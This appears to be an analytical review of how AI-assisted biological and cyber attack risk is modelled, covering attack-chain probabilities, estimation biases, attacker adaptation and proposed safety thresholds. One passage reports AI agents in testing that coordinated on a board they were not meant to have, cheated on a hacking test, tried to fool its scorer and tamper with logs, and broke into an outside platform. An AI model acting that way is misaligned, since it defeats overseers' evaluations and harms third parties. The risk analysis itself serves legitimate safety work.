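Medians from a small group can also be hard to interpret together. The six experts' median chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, even though the scenario doesn't make epidemics less deadly. The two medians can come from different experts, so dividing one by the other may give a ratio that no expert believes.

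Righetti also considers an AI system that helps identify a virus likely to cause a severe epidemic. Raising E to 30% and D to 10 million increases the yearly chance only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it increases expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000.

### The laboratory trial with novices

L is the one factor that researchers can study directly with volunteers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the trial of 153 novices whose results experts had tried to predict. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or were short. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results.

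Four people (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks with AI, and five (6.6%) did so with only the internet. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. In relative terms, AI could have cut the success rate by about four-fifths or almost tripled it.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is compatible with the result for the core set, because three tasks with an uplift of 1.4 each would give a combined uplift of about 2.7, and the trial had too few successes (nine in total) to rule that out.

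For Righetti's model, the absolute difference is more informative than the ratio. The AI scenario requires L for graduates to rise by 10 percentage points, and the trial suggests the AI models of mid-2025 fell short of this. The comparison is approximate because the scenario allows three months and requires a complete synthesis. If AI multiplied L for graduates by 1.4, from 1% to 1.4%, and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 0.16% to about 0.17%.

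The result without AI may matter as much. Righetti puts L for graduates at 1%, but 6.6% of the novices completed the core tasks with only the internet. They had a working laboratory and eight weeks to use it, and these tasks are probably easier than a full synthesis, so 6.6% is likely too high for L. But if L were 6.6%, the baseline chance of an epidemic would double to 0.34%.

The trial can't show what AI adds in late 2026, because models have improved greatly since it was run. Later evidence is less direct. Anterola and colleagues summarise Anthropic's own trials, in which Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores for laboratory protocols by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, by 1.97. Testers judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no single plan was both much better because of AI and likely to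 succeed.

Anterola and colleagues warn that the small samples make these differences hard to distinguish from noise, and that a model may perform worse when it recognises a test. The ratio of two protocols' scores also doesn't give the ratio of their success rates. A protocol with twice the score could still fail every time if one essential part is wrong, or it could often succeed where the other never does. The scores are a reason to run another laboratory trial with current models, but modellers can't use them as a value for L.

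### A six-step chain without a number

Righetti puts all the laboratory work into one factor. Anterola and colleagues instead divide a biological attack into six steps, based on a chain that OpenAI uses and on earlier biosecurity models:

| Step | Main barrier |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Information |
| Acquisition | Physical access and screening |
| Enhancement | Practical skill |
| Formulation | Practical skill |
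| Delivery | Physical and operational difficulty |
| Evasion | Institutions |

Anterola and colleagues join the six steps with an AND gate but treat acquisition and delivery as OR gates, because attackers may have several routes at each. Considering only one route at either step would make the product of the steps' probabilities too low. They acknowledge that experts disagree about how far attackers could substitute one route for another, and that this probably depends on the attacker's skill.

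The chain has two other problems that could make the product too low. First, it requires enhancement, although the novice scenario concerns a known agent and Righetti treats this kind of step as optional. An attacker who doesn't need a step should be assigned a probability of 1 for it. Second, screening appears twice, as a barrier to acquisition and as something the attacker must get around under evasion. Unless the modeller separates the two carefully, the product will count the same difficulty twice.

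Anterola and colleagues do not quantify the chain. For cyberattacks, they could base estimates on breach reports, known software flaws and tests in which AI systems attack a whole simulated network. For biological attacks, nobody has observed the number of sophisticated attempts in a typical year, the success rate of the whole chain or the harm from a success. Expert estimates could fill the gap, but Anterola and colleagues found no published study that covers every step separately, states a clear baseline and has support across AI companies. They also found no biological test that covers the whole chain, leaves room for better models to score higher and has been validated by the wider field.

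Righetti had much the same evidence and still produced a number. The two decisions are compatible because the numbers would serve different purposes. Righetti wanted to show what various assumptions imply, and a wide range is useful for that. Anterola and colleagues wanted a limit that an outside auditor could enforce, and a company could easily dispute a limit based on guesses. But even without a number, a company that releases a model is acting on some judgement of the risk, even if nobody has written it down.

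A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, is working on chemical and biological risks in connection with the EU AI Act. SaferAI, which led the cyber models, is responsible for the consortium's risk modelling. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues described expert estimates for each biological step as still missing. They hope the consortium will help develop a standard way to obtain them.

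### Does knowledge matter while the physical steps stay hard?

AI has improved most at the steps of a biological attack that depend on information. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22% for human experts, and that an older test of knowledge about biological threats no longer distinguishes between strong models. They make the weakest-link argument that such gains may do little to raise the overall risk as long as acquisition, formulation and delivery remain very hard.

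The argument conflicts with their formula if it is a claim about uplift, because doubling any factor in a product doubles the result, however small the other factors are. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of completing all the steps that depend on knowledge and a 0.1% chance of then completing the physical ones. The attack succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If AI makes the knowledge steps certain, it succeeds once in 1,000, a tenfold uplift, even though the physical steps are no easier.

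The physical steps limit the absolute chance of success, so no amount of help with knowledge can raise it above 0.1% in this example. Whether that is reassuring depends on the number of attempts and the deaths per success. With one attempt per year and 2.5 million deaths per success, expected deaths would rise from 250 to 2,500 per year. The same probabilities would hardly matter for an attack that could kill ten people.

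A more convincing version of the argument is that doubling the number of people who complete the knowledge steps doubles total successes only if the people AI adds are as good at the physical steps as those who were already getting through. Suppose 100 skilled people complete the knowledge steps and 10 of them complete the physical ones. AI then brings another 100 people through the knowledge steps, but they have little practical skill and only one completes the physical steps. Total successes rise only from 10 to 11, and the conditional probability of the physical steps in the chain rule falls from 10% to 5.5%.

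Researchers could test the weakest-link argument by selecting novices who complete the knowledge steps only with AI and comparing their practical performance with that of people who needed no help. If the novices do far worse, tests of knowledge exaggerate the uplift. If AI also coaches the novices through the practical work, the difference may be small.

Anterola and colleagues go too far when they write that gains on knowledge tests that models have already mastered leave an attack's chance of success unchanged. A better model may add nothing at the steps those tests cover, but the help from earlier models still counts when the baseline is a world without AI. Top scores on such tests show that AI is good at the task, but do not show whether attackers could do it without AI.

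Peppin and colleagues raise a better objection to counting the knowledge steps, arguing that what matters most is how much AI adds to the information people can already find online. A 2024 RAND trial supports their doubts, because teams with AI produced attack plans no more viable than those of teams with only the internet. If attackers could already complete the knowledge steps most of the time, AI could provide little uplift on those steps. But the trial tested much weaker models than today's, and AI can answer questions about a particular failed experiment, which a search engine can't.

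### Are the hard steps becoming easier?

The physical steps set this limit only while they stay hard, and Anterola and colleagues think AI is already making them easier. They cite AI systems that plan laboratory work for non-specialists, and one that uses smart glasses and robots to assist people during experiments. They also cite Brent and McKelvey, who reported in a 2025 paper for RAND that current models could guide users through laboratory work that supposedly required hands-on experience. If so, some of what modellers class as practical skill is information that an AI system can supply.

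*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which also draws on Brent and McKelvey, predicts that AI agents will lower the barriers further by speeding up planning and linking the steps of an attack. An agent that helps with the whole sequence would make the steps more dependent on one another.

None of the systems that Anterola and colleagues cite has carried out a complete attack, and guidance that looks correct to an expert may not be enough for a novice. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives good reason for caution, because few participants completed the core tasks even though their AI models did well on biology tests. But the trial covered only one moment in a period of rapid change, and small improvements at the hard steps would compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three physical steps from 5% to 10%, each step would still stop nine attempts out of ten, but the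 chance of passing all three would be eight times as high.

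## Where multiplying steps misleads

Errors in the step estimates compound along an attack chain, just as small improvements do. In the small-company ransomware model, nine steps have a baseline probability below 100%, and Murray and colleagues multiply these probabilities to get a 6.4% chance of success. If each of the nine estimates were five percentage points too low, the true chance would be 11.7%. That error would be slightly larger than the modeled effect of October 2025 AI, which raises the chance of success to 11%.

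### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to about 2% (0.5⁶). Trump won the nomination, and Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

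One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Better evidence comes from partway through the race. In early 2016 Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, pointed out that Trump had already passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

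Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and blames it on three habits. People use unconditional probabilities for the later stages. They avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough stages. They forget alternative routes that would make some of the stages unnecessary.

To see how much conditioning matters, suppose a forecaster in 2015 had given Trump a 20% chance of being a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance of being a weak one, who would pass each stage 40% of the time. The average chance per stage is 50%, as in Silver's forecast, but the chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 11%, seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market odds. Multiplying average step probabilities likewise understates an attack chain's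 chance of success when attackers differ in skill.

Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule isn't enough, because people who imagine four successes change their minds much less than people who see them happen. Experts on attacks could have the same difficulty, so it would probably help to have them explain how an attacker completed the earlier steps before they estimate the next one.

Avoiding extreme probabilities can distort the result just as much. If an attacker passes each of ten easy steps 95% of the time, independently, the whole chain succeeds 60% of the time. An expert who never gives a step more than 80% would put it at 11%. To check for this, the modeller can ask for the probability of passing several easy steps together and compare it with the product of the separate estimates.

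Yudkowsky was worried about estimates that come out too low, but the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes estimates too high when the steps are very hard. Three steps with a 1% chance each give one success in a million attempts. If an expert feels that 1% is too extreme and answers 5% for each step, the estimate becomes one in 8,000, which is 125 times too high. This could easily happen in models of biological attacks, where some steps may stop nearly everyone.

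### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors could one day revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that all the probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps going well. Kaufman had left out alternative routes because the most obvious one, reviving the body physically, seemed to have less than a 0.1% chance. Kaufman admitted one mistake, which was that a first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

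Kaufman also defends the method in general by pointing to businesses, which use it to estimate what share of potential customers will complete every step towards a purchase. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the share directly. But a business can count the customers who remain at each step, so each rate is already conditional on the earlier steps. Someone modelling an AI-assisted attack usually has to imagine which attackers remain, so the business example is much weaker evidence that the method works for attacks.

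The chain rule is exact, so a long list of steps and a small product don't show that anyone has made a mistake. A critic has to point to a probability that isn't conditioned on the earlier steps or is too moderate, or to a route the modeller left out. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post fairly complained that the word "fallacy" encourages people to skip this work. Yudkowsky called Kaufman's estimate an "egregious" example without showing which of its numbers were wrong.

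### Listing too many routes

The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, can happen at an OR gate. Suppose an attacker has ten independent routes into a network, each with a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 9.6%. If an expert finds 1% too extreme and says 5% for each, the result is 40%. Adding routes also raises the estimate, so someone who wants an attack to look likely can keep adding them, just as a sceptic can lower the estimate by adding steps.

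Long lists also tend to contain overlapping routes. "Phishing" and "stolen passwords" may describe the same attack, in which case counting both overstates the total risk.

Kaufman's consistency test also applies here. An expert might give a 50% chance that the attacker gets in by at least one method, a 50% chance that phishing works and a 50% chance that exploiting a software flaw works. These answers are consistent only if the two routes always succeed or fail together. Asking for the total probability as well as the probability of each route would reveal any inconsistency.

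### Repeated attempts

An attacker with a 5% chance of success who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. But if most attackers lack a skill they need, trying again hardly helps them. The table shows the chance of at least one success under three assumptions, all of which give an average success rate of 5% per attempt:

| Attempts | Every attacker has an independent 5% chance each time | 10% of attackers have the skill and succeed half the time | 5% of attackers have the skill and always succeed |
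|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 9.7% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |

The expected number of successes after 20 attempts is one per attacker in every column. The error therefore doesn't matter for ransomware, where each success adds a new victim and the modeller wants the total. It matters a lot when one success is enough, as with starting an epidemic or stealing a particular secret. In those cases the modeller needs to know why attempts fail, because an attacker who was unlucky may succeed on the next attempt, while one who lacks a necessary skill will usually fail again.

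Even when only the total matters, the success rate must be averaged over attempts, not over attackers. Suppose one group makes 300 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, and another makes 100 with a 2% success rate. Together they succeed 32 times a year. The average of the two groups' rates is 6%, which would give only 24 successes from 400 attempts.

Attackers can also retry a single step. If a test gives people one try at each of three steps and they pass each half the time, multiplying gives a 12.5% chance of passing all three. With three independent tries at each step, the chance would be 67%. But a failure can prevent further attempts. If every failed attack carries a 30% chance of arrest, an attacker with an independent 5% chance of success each time will eventually succeed only about 15% of the time, however many attempts they plan.

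The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made a mistake about repeated attacks in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The assessment allowed terrorists who had succeeded once to keep attacking until the authorities stopped them. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected total is:

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

For λ = 0.9 this is 10. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the original formula gave 1.25. After the reviewers pointed out the discrepancy, they received a new formula that gave 91. They also doubted that any such formula would be realistic, because after one attack the authorities would change their defences and the old probabilities would no longer apply.

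### Attackers who adapt

The DHS assessment used an event tree with 17 stages, and analysts solved it separately for each of 28 biological agents. Some stages were chances for the authorities to intervene, but most were decisions by the terrorists, such as which target to choose. Experts supplied a probability for every outcome of every stage, including the terrorists' decisions. The tree could have up to 350 million paths for each agent.

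The National Research Council, which reviewed the assessment for the National Academies in 2008, objected to treating terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities, because terrorists watch what defenders do and look for weaknesses. The reviewers thought the probability of a terrorist's choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input from experts. In the DHS tree, even a discovery that completely changed how dangerous an agent was thought to be would not have changed the probability that terrorists chose it. The reviewers advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. DHS, which had commissioned the review, promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to take up what was credible and substantiated.

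In a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell and colleagues defended estimating risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, its chance of success and the harm from a success. They argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, so estimating a terrorist's choice is not fundamentally different from estimating whether a machine will fail. Analysts can also use intelligence about terrorists' aims and abilities to set the probabilities.

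Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike machines, can learn things the analyst doesn't know and act on them. They might even read the analysis. If terrorists avoid the attacks the analyst ranks as most likely, their response makes the ranking wrong. If they instead try whatever the analyst thinks is most likely to succeed, a random ranking would be just as accurate.

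Their main example works even if the analysis stays secret. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill 1 million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the defences, which would cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Brown and Cox compare several assumptions about what the attacker can find out before choosing. Their numbers imply these expected deaths:

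| What the attacker can find out first | Defend only against B | Split the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.)

If the attacker can't learn anything, they will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can test B first, they will switch to A whenever B would fail, so splitting the defences is better. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the best worst case. Here that is splitting, with a worst case of 144,000 deaths compared with 342,000 for concentrating on B.

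The example also shows why assuming fixed choices tends to make an estimate too low. An attacker who always tries B succeeds 60% of the time, but one who can test B first and switch to A if B would fail succeeds 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72% of the time. Brown and Cox wrongly say that the risk is lowest if the attacker can test both plans. Such an attacker gives up when neither plan would work, so there are fewer attacks, but the chance of a successful attack is still 72%.

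In another of their examples, the defender has good records of past attacks but doesn't know which ones elite attackers carried out:

| Successful attacks | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker do about twice as well with method 2. Method 1 looks four times as dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. If the defender makes method 1 harder and attackers switch to method 2, more of their attacks could succeed than before.

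Ezell responded that Brown and Cox had only "repackaged" limitations already acknowledged in the 2010 article. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox replied that this refuted none of their examples. They added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

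Ezell and colleagues are right that an analyst can give a sensible probability for someone else's choice. In the two-plan example, an analyst who knows that the attacker will test B can say there is a 60% chance of plan B and a 40% chance of plan A. But it is a mistake to keep using such probabilities after changing the defences, because the attacker may then choose differently. Brown and Cox are therefore most convincing about comparing defences, one of the main purposes of the DHS assessment. Their complete dismissal of expert forecasts is less convincing. They cite a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock to argue that such forecasts are slightly worse than random guesses, but Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and others in which forecasting by judgement showed promise.

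For AI companies, the problem is most serious when they estimate the value of a safeguard. In the ransomware model, October 2025 AI adds $154 million to annual losses. Suppose one company's AI system causes all of this increase, and the company makes the system useless to criminals. If the model treats the criminals' choices as fixed, the safeguard saves $154 million a year. If 70% of them can switch to an equally good system, it saves only $46 million. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns more generally that cyber models built on past data quickly become obsolete because attackers adapt. Defenders adapt too, and a model that leaves out their response will tend to overestimate the harm.

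### Calculating the attacker's choice

With game theory, an analyst can calculate an attacker's choice instead of asking experts to estimate it. Suppose an attack on a large target would cost $10 million and an attack on a small one $4 million, and the defender can fully protect only one of them at a time. If the defender always protects the large target, the attacker will choose the small one. The defender's best strategy is to protect the large target 71% of the time, at random, which makes the expected loss about $2.9 million for either attack. The attacker's best reply is to attack the small target 71% of the time, so an expert who assumed that attackers usually go for the most valuable target would be wrong.

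The National Research Council proposed three models of this general kind. In one, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then responds as well as possible. A National Academies appendix calls this model prescriptive, meaning it is meant to recommend where to invest, not to predict what terrorists will do. The reviewers also discussed having a red team play the terrorists.

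Standard game theory assumes that both sides know each other's aims and options, which is unrealistic for criminals and terrorists. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a method, adversarial risk analysis, that does not need this assumption. The defender puts probabilities on what the attacker wants and knows, and works out what the attacker would do in each case. Experts still have to supply those probabilities, but the attacker's choice can change when the defences do.

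Models that assume a perfectly rational attacker are better for choosing defences than for estimating annual harm. Real attackers miss opportunities, and the National Research Council accepted that its approach would tend to overestimate risk.

### Medians, most likely values and means

Expected harm is a mean, so multiplying medians or most likely values underestimates it when quantities such as the number of attackers or deaths could be far above the best guess.

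If a quantity follows a lognormal distribution, the gap between its mean and its median has a simple formula:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quantity's natural logarithm. When a modeller multiplies several independent quantities, the gaps between mean and median multiply too:

| 90% range of each factor | Mean ÷ median, one factor | Mean ÷ median, product of three factors |
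|---|---|---|
| One-third of the median to 3 times the median | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| One-tenth of the median to 10 times the median | 2.7 | 19 |

Some of Righetti's inputs are in the bottom row. The central estimate is that 0.03 per million science and engineering graduates would attempt an attack each year, which implies a mean of about 0.08 per million. The final results also have wide ranges. Fitting lognormal curves to the yearly chance of an epidemic gives means of roughly 0.35% at the baseline and 2.6% with AI, compared with Righetti's medians of 0.15% and 1.05%.

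The mean is the right figure even for the chance of a single event. Someone who thinks the yearly chance of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should make decisions as if it were 1%. The National Academies reviewers criticised DHS on this basis for collecting a whole distribution for each probability, when the means would have given the same expected deaths. The means do give the same result if the uncertainties at different steps are independent, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer if the same doubt affects several steps.

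The full distributions are still useful for other purposes. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues want to be able to say they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which they couldn't do with means alone. The distributions also show which inputs most need further research.

For steps that usually succeed, the bias goes the other way. A probability with a most likely value of 0.8 has more room below it than above. One beta curve that peaks at 0.8, for example, has a mean of 0.71. Multiplying the most likely values of five such steps gives 0.33, while multiplying the means gives 0.19. A model with many likely steps and a few open-ended quantities can therefore contain both errors. Turning each estimate into a curve before multiplying, then using the mean, corrects both.

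### Partial success

Most attack-chain models include harm only from attacks in which every step succeeds. In the ransomware model, 60% of attempts get into the company's network but only 6.4% complete the attack, so about 54% get in and then fail. If each of these failures costs the victim $20,000 to investigate and repair, they add about $10,700 per attempt to the roughly $52,000 expected from completed attacks. Leaving them out makes the estimate about a sixth too low. Criminals who copy the data also fail to encrypt the systems in 20% of cases, but they could still demand money to keep the data private.

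Multiplying steps can also hide some of the effect of AI. If AI helps many more amateurs break into networks but doesn't help them finish their attacks, the number of completed attacks stays the same while clean-up costs grow.

The estimate can be too high if the modeller counts partial successes as full ones. Suppose half of all successful attacks do full damage and the other half do only a tenth as much, but the modeller takes the damage figure from well-known cases in which everything worked. The true average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of that figure, so the estimate is about 1.8 times the true value.

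The remedy for both errors is to give each possible outcome of an attack its own probability and harm. Where success can be partial, the modeller can represent it as a fraction instead of a pass or a fail. The DHS assessment estimated casualties this way, multiplying an attack's intended scale by several factors for how far it would fall short.

### Missing attacks

Leaving a route out of an OR gate makes an estimate too low, and leaving out a whole kind of attack can make it much too low. All nine of Murray and colleagues' cyber scenarios start with human attackers, so they don't cover incidents like the one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although no person had set out to attack it.

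*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on a message board they were not supposed to have. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs.

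Murray and colleagues set out to model deliberate misuse, so this isn't really a flaw in their nine models, but it would be a mistake to treat their results as the total cyber risk from AI. Because the number of human attackers was zero, the product would be zero however the existing factors were adjusted. A new model would have to start from other quantities, such as the number of test runs per year and the chance that agents in a run attack an outside system. The break-in is also a problem for the method because tests of hacking skill, which the models use as risk indicators, turned out to be a source of risk themselves.

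Models of a single victim can also miss harm that spreads. Suppose 5% of successful attacks on a software supplier spread to 100 of its customers, and each customer loses as much as the supplier. The average successful attack then does six times as much harm as the supplier alone suffers (1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6).

Modellers can't list every possible attack, but they can check how many real incidents their scenarios missed. If 20 serious incidents happen in a year and only 16 fit a scenario, multiplying the model's estimated total by 20/16 = 1.25 gives a rough correction. This correction will be too small if the missed attacks are also the most harmful.

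### Which way the errors go

A modeller can't correct for all these errors by simply raising or lowering the final number, because they don't all go the same way:

| Error | Usual effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Using unconditional probabilities when success at one step makes the next more likely | Too low |
| Avoiding probabilities near 1 for easy steps | Too low |
| Avoiding probabilities near 0 for hard steps | Too high |
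| Listing many unlikely routes and overestimating each | Too high |
| Ignoring retries within a step | Too low |
| Treating repeated attempts as independent when the attacker lacks a needed skill | Chance of at least one success too high; expected number unchanged |
| Keeping attackers' choices fixed when defences change | Too low |
| Leaving out defenders' responses | Too high |
| Assuming a perfectly rational attacker | Too high |
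| Multiplying medians or most likely values of open-ended quantities | Too low |
| Multiplying most likely values of steps that usually succeed | Too high |
| Ignoring harm from partial success | Too low |
| Counting partial success as full success | Too high |
| Leaving out a kind of attack or the spread of harm | Too low |

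## Setting a safety threshold: modelled risk or whole-chain test

AI companies need a rule for deciding when a new model requires stronger safeguards. The rule could use a risk calculated from separate steps, with all the possible errors described above, or a whole-chain test, which measures how often an entire sequence of steps is completed. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues calculated how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to the annual harm from cyberattacks, but they based their proposed threshold on a whole-chain test.

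### The calculation of added cyber harm

The baseline is $500 billion a year in global damage from cybercrime, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti estimated this in a 2026 study, using victim surveys and security spending figures. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

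They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause if anyone could use the model online, then multiply by the success rate of those attempts and the harm per success:

| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
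| Simple malware | 3 million | 0.12 | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 0.20 | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, small companies | 50,000 | 0.30 | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 0.60 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 2,500 | 0.60 | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | | | | $0.25 billion |
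| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The first four types, which need the least skill, account for 73% of the total.

Only the $500 billion baseline and the 0.60 success rate of Mythos Preview in a simulated attack have direct outside support. The researchers assumed the rest. They chose the baseline values for the ten types to add up to $500 billion, and they acknowledge that the large share of low-skill attacks is a modelling choice rather than a finding.

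Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but doesn't give a percentage. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap AI models, which fits the assumption that much of the added harm comes from ordinary attacks.

The total hardly depends on whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. If the success rate against large companies were 0.20 instead of 0.60, the total would be $55.9 billion. If it were zero, the total would still be $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. A model that fails every simulated attack and one that usually succeeds would therefore both exceed a $1 billion threshold.

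The calculation also applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, although existing attackers can use AI too. If existing attackers in the first six rows also reached those rates, they would add another $96.5 billion, bringing the total to about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues' general formula includes this effect, but their table does not.

### Defensive AI

The $67.9 billion assumes that AI gives defenders no help. To see how much this matters, Anterola and colleagues suppose that defensive AI prevents part of the added harm from low-skill attacks:

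| Share of added low-skill harm prevented | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

Even the last figure is far above $1 billion. But defensive AI could prevent attacks that would have happened without AI. A 14% reduction in the $500 billion baseline would offset the entire $67.9 billion, so the calculation can't show whether AI makes cybercrime worse overall.

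Defenders may not gain that much soon. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin also reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while no comparable rise in attacks had appeared by September.

### Multipliers for release conditions

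A dangerous model does less harm if fewer attackers can use it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier for each way of releasing a model, relative to public online access:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it (open weights) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, online | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, online with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
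| Approved users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for approved users is lowest for amateurs, who would rarely pass identity checks, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

Safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm below $1 billion (1 / 67.9 ≈ 0.015). Approved access meets this target in the table only because the assumed multipliers are low. If it let through 2% of the harm from low-skill attacks, instead of the assumed 0.1–0.5%, the total would be about $1.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat 1.5% as something for auditors to check, using data on fake identities, stolen accounts and ways around the model's filters.

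### The Last Ones

The 0.60 comes from The Last Ones, a simulated attack built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a company network with about 20 machines in four sections and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The AI system starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the 32 steps form nine milestones, so testers can also measure partial progress.

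AISI built the test network because even expert-level hacking puzzles test skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines. A test of the whole attack includes retries and any dependence between steps, which modellers would otherwise have to estimate.

The table gives the number of complete attacks, with 95% intervals calculated from those counts:

| AI model | Release | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
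|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | April 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the result for the first version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the result for the newer version and also puts GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10, one more than the figure Anterola and colleagues use. There were too few attempts to rank GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview reliably. But the average number of steps completed rose from 11 for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and about 22 for GPT-5.5, which shows rapid progress.

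Performance also depends on the computing budget, which AISI measures in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed for an attacker willing to pay for more.

### A threshold of one complete attack

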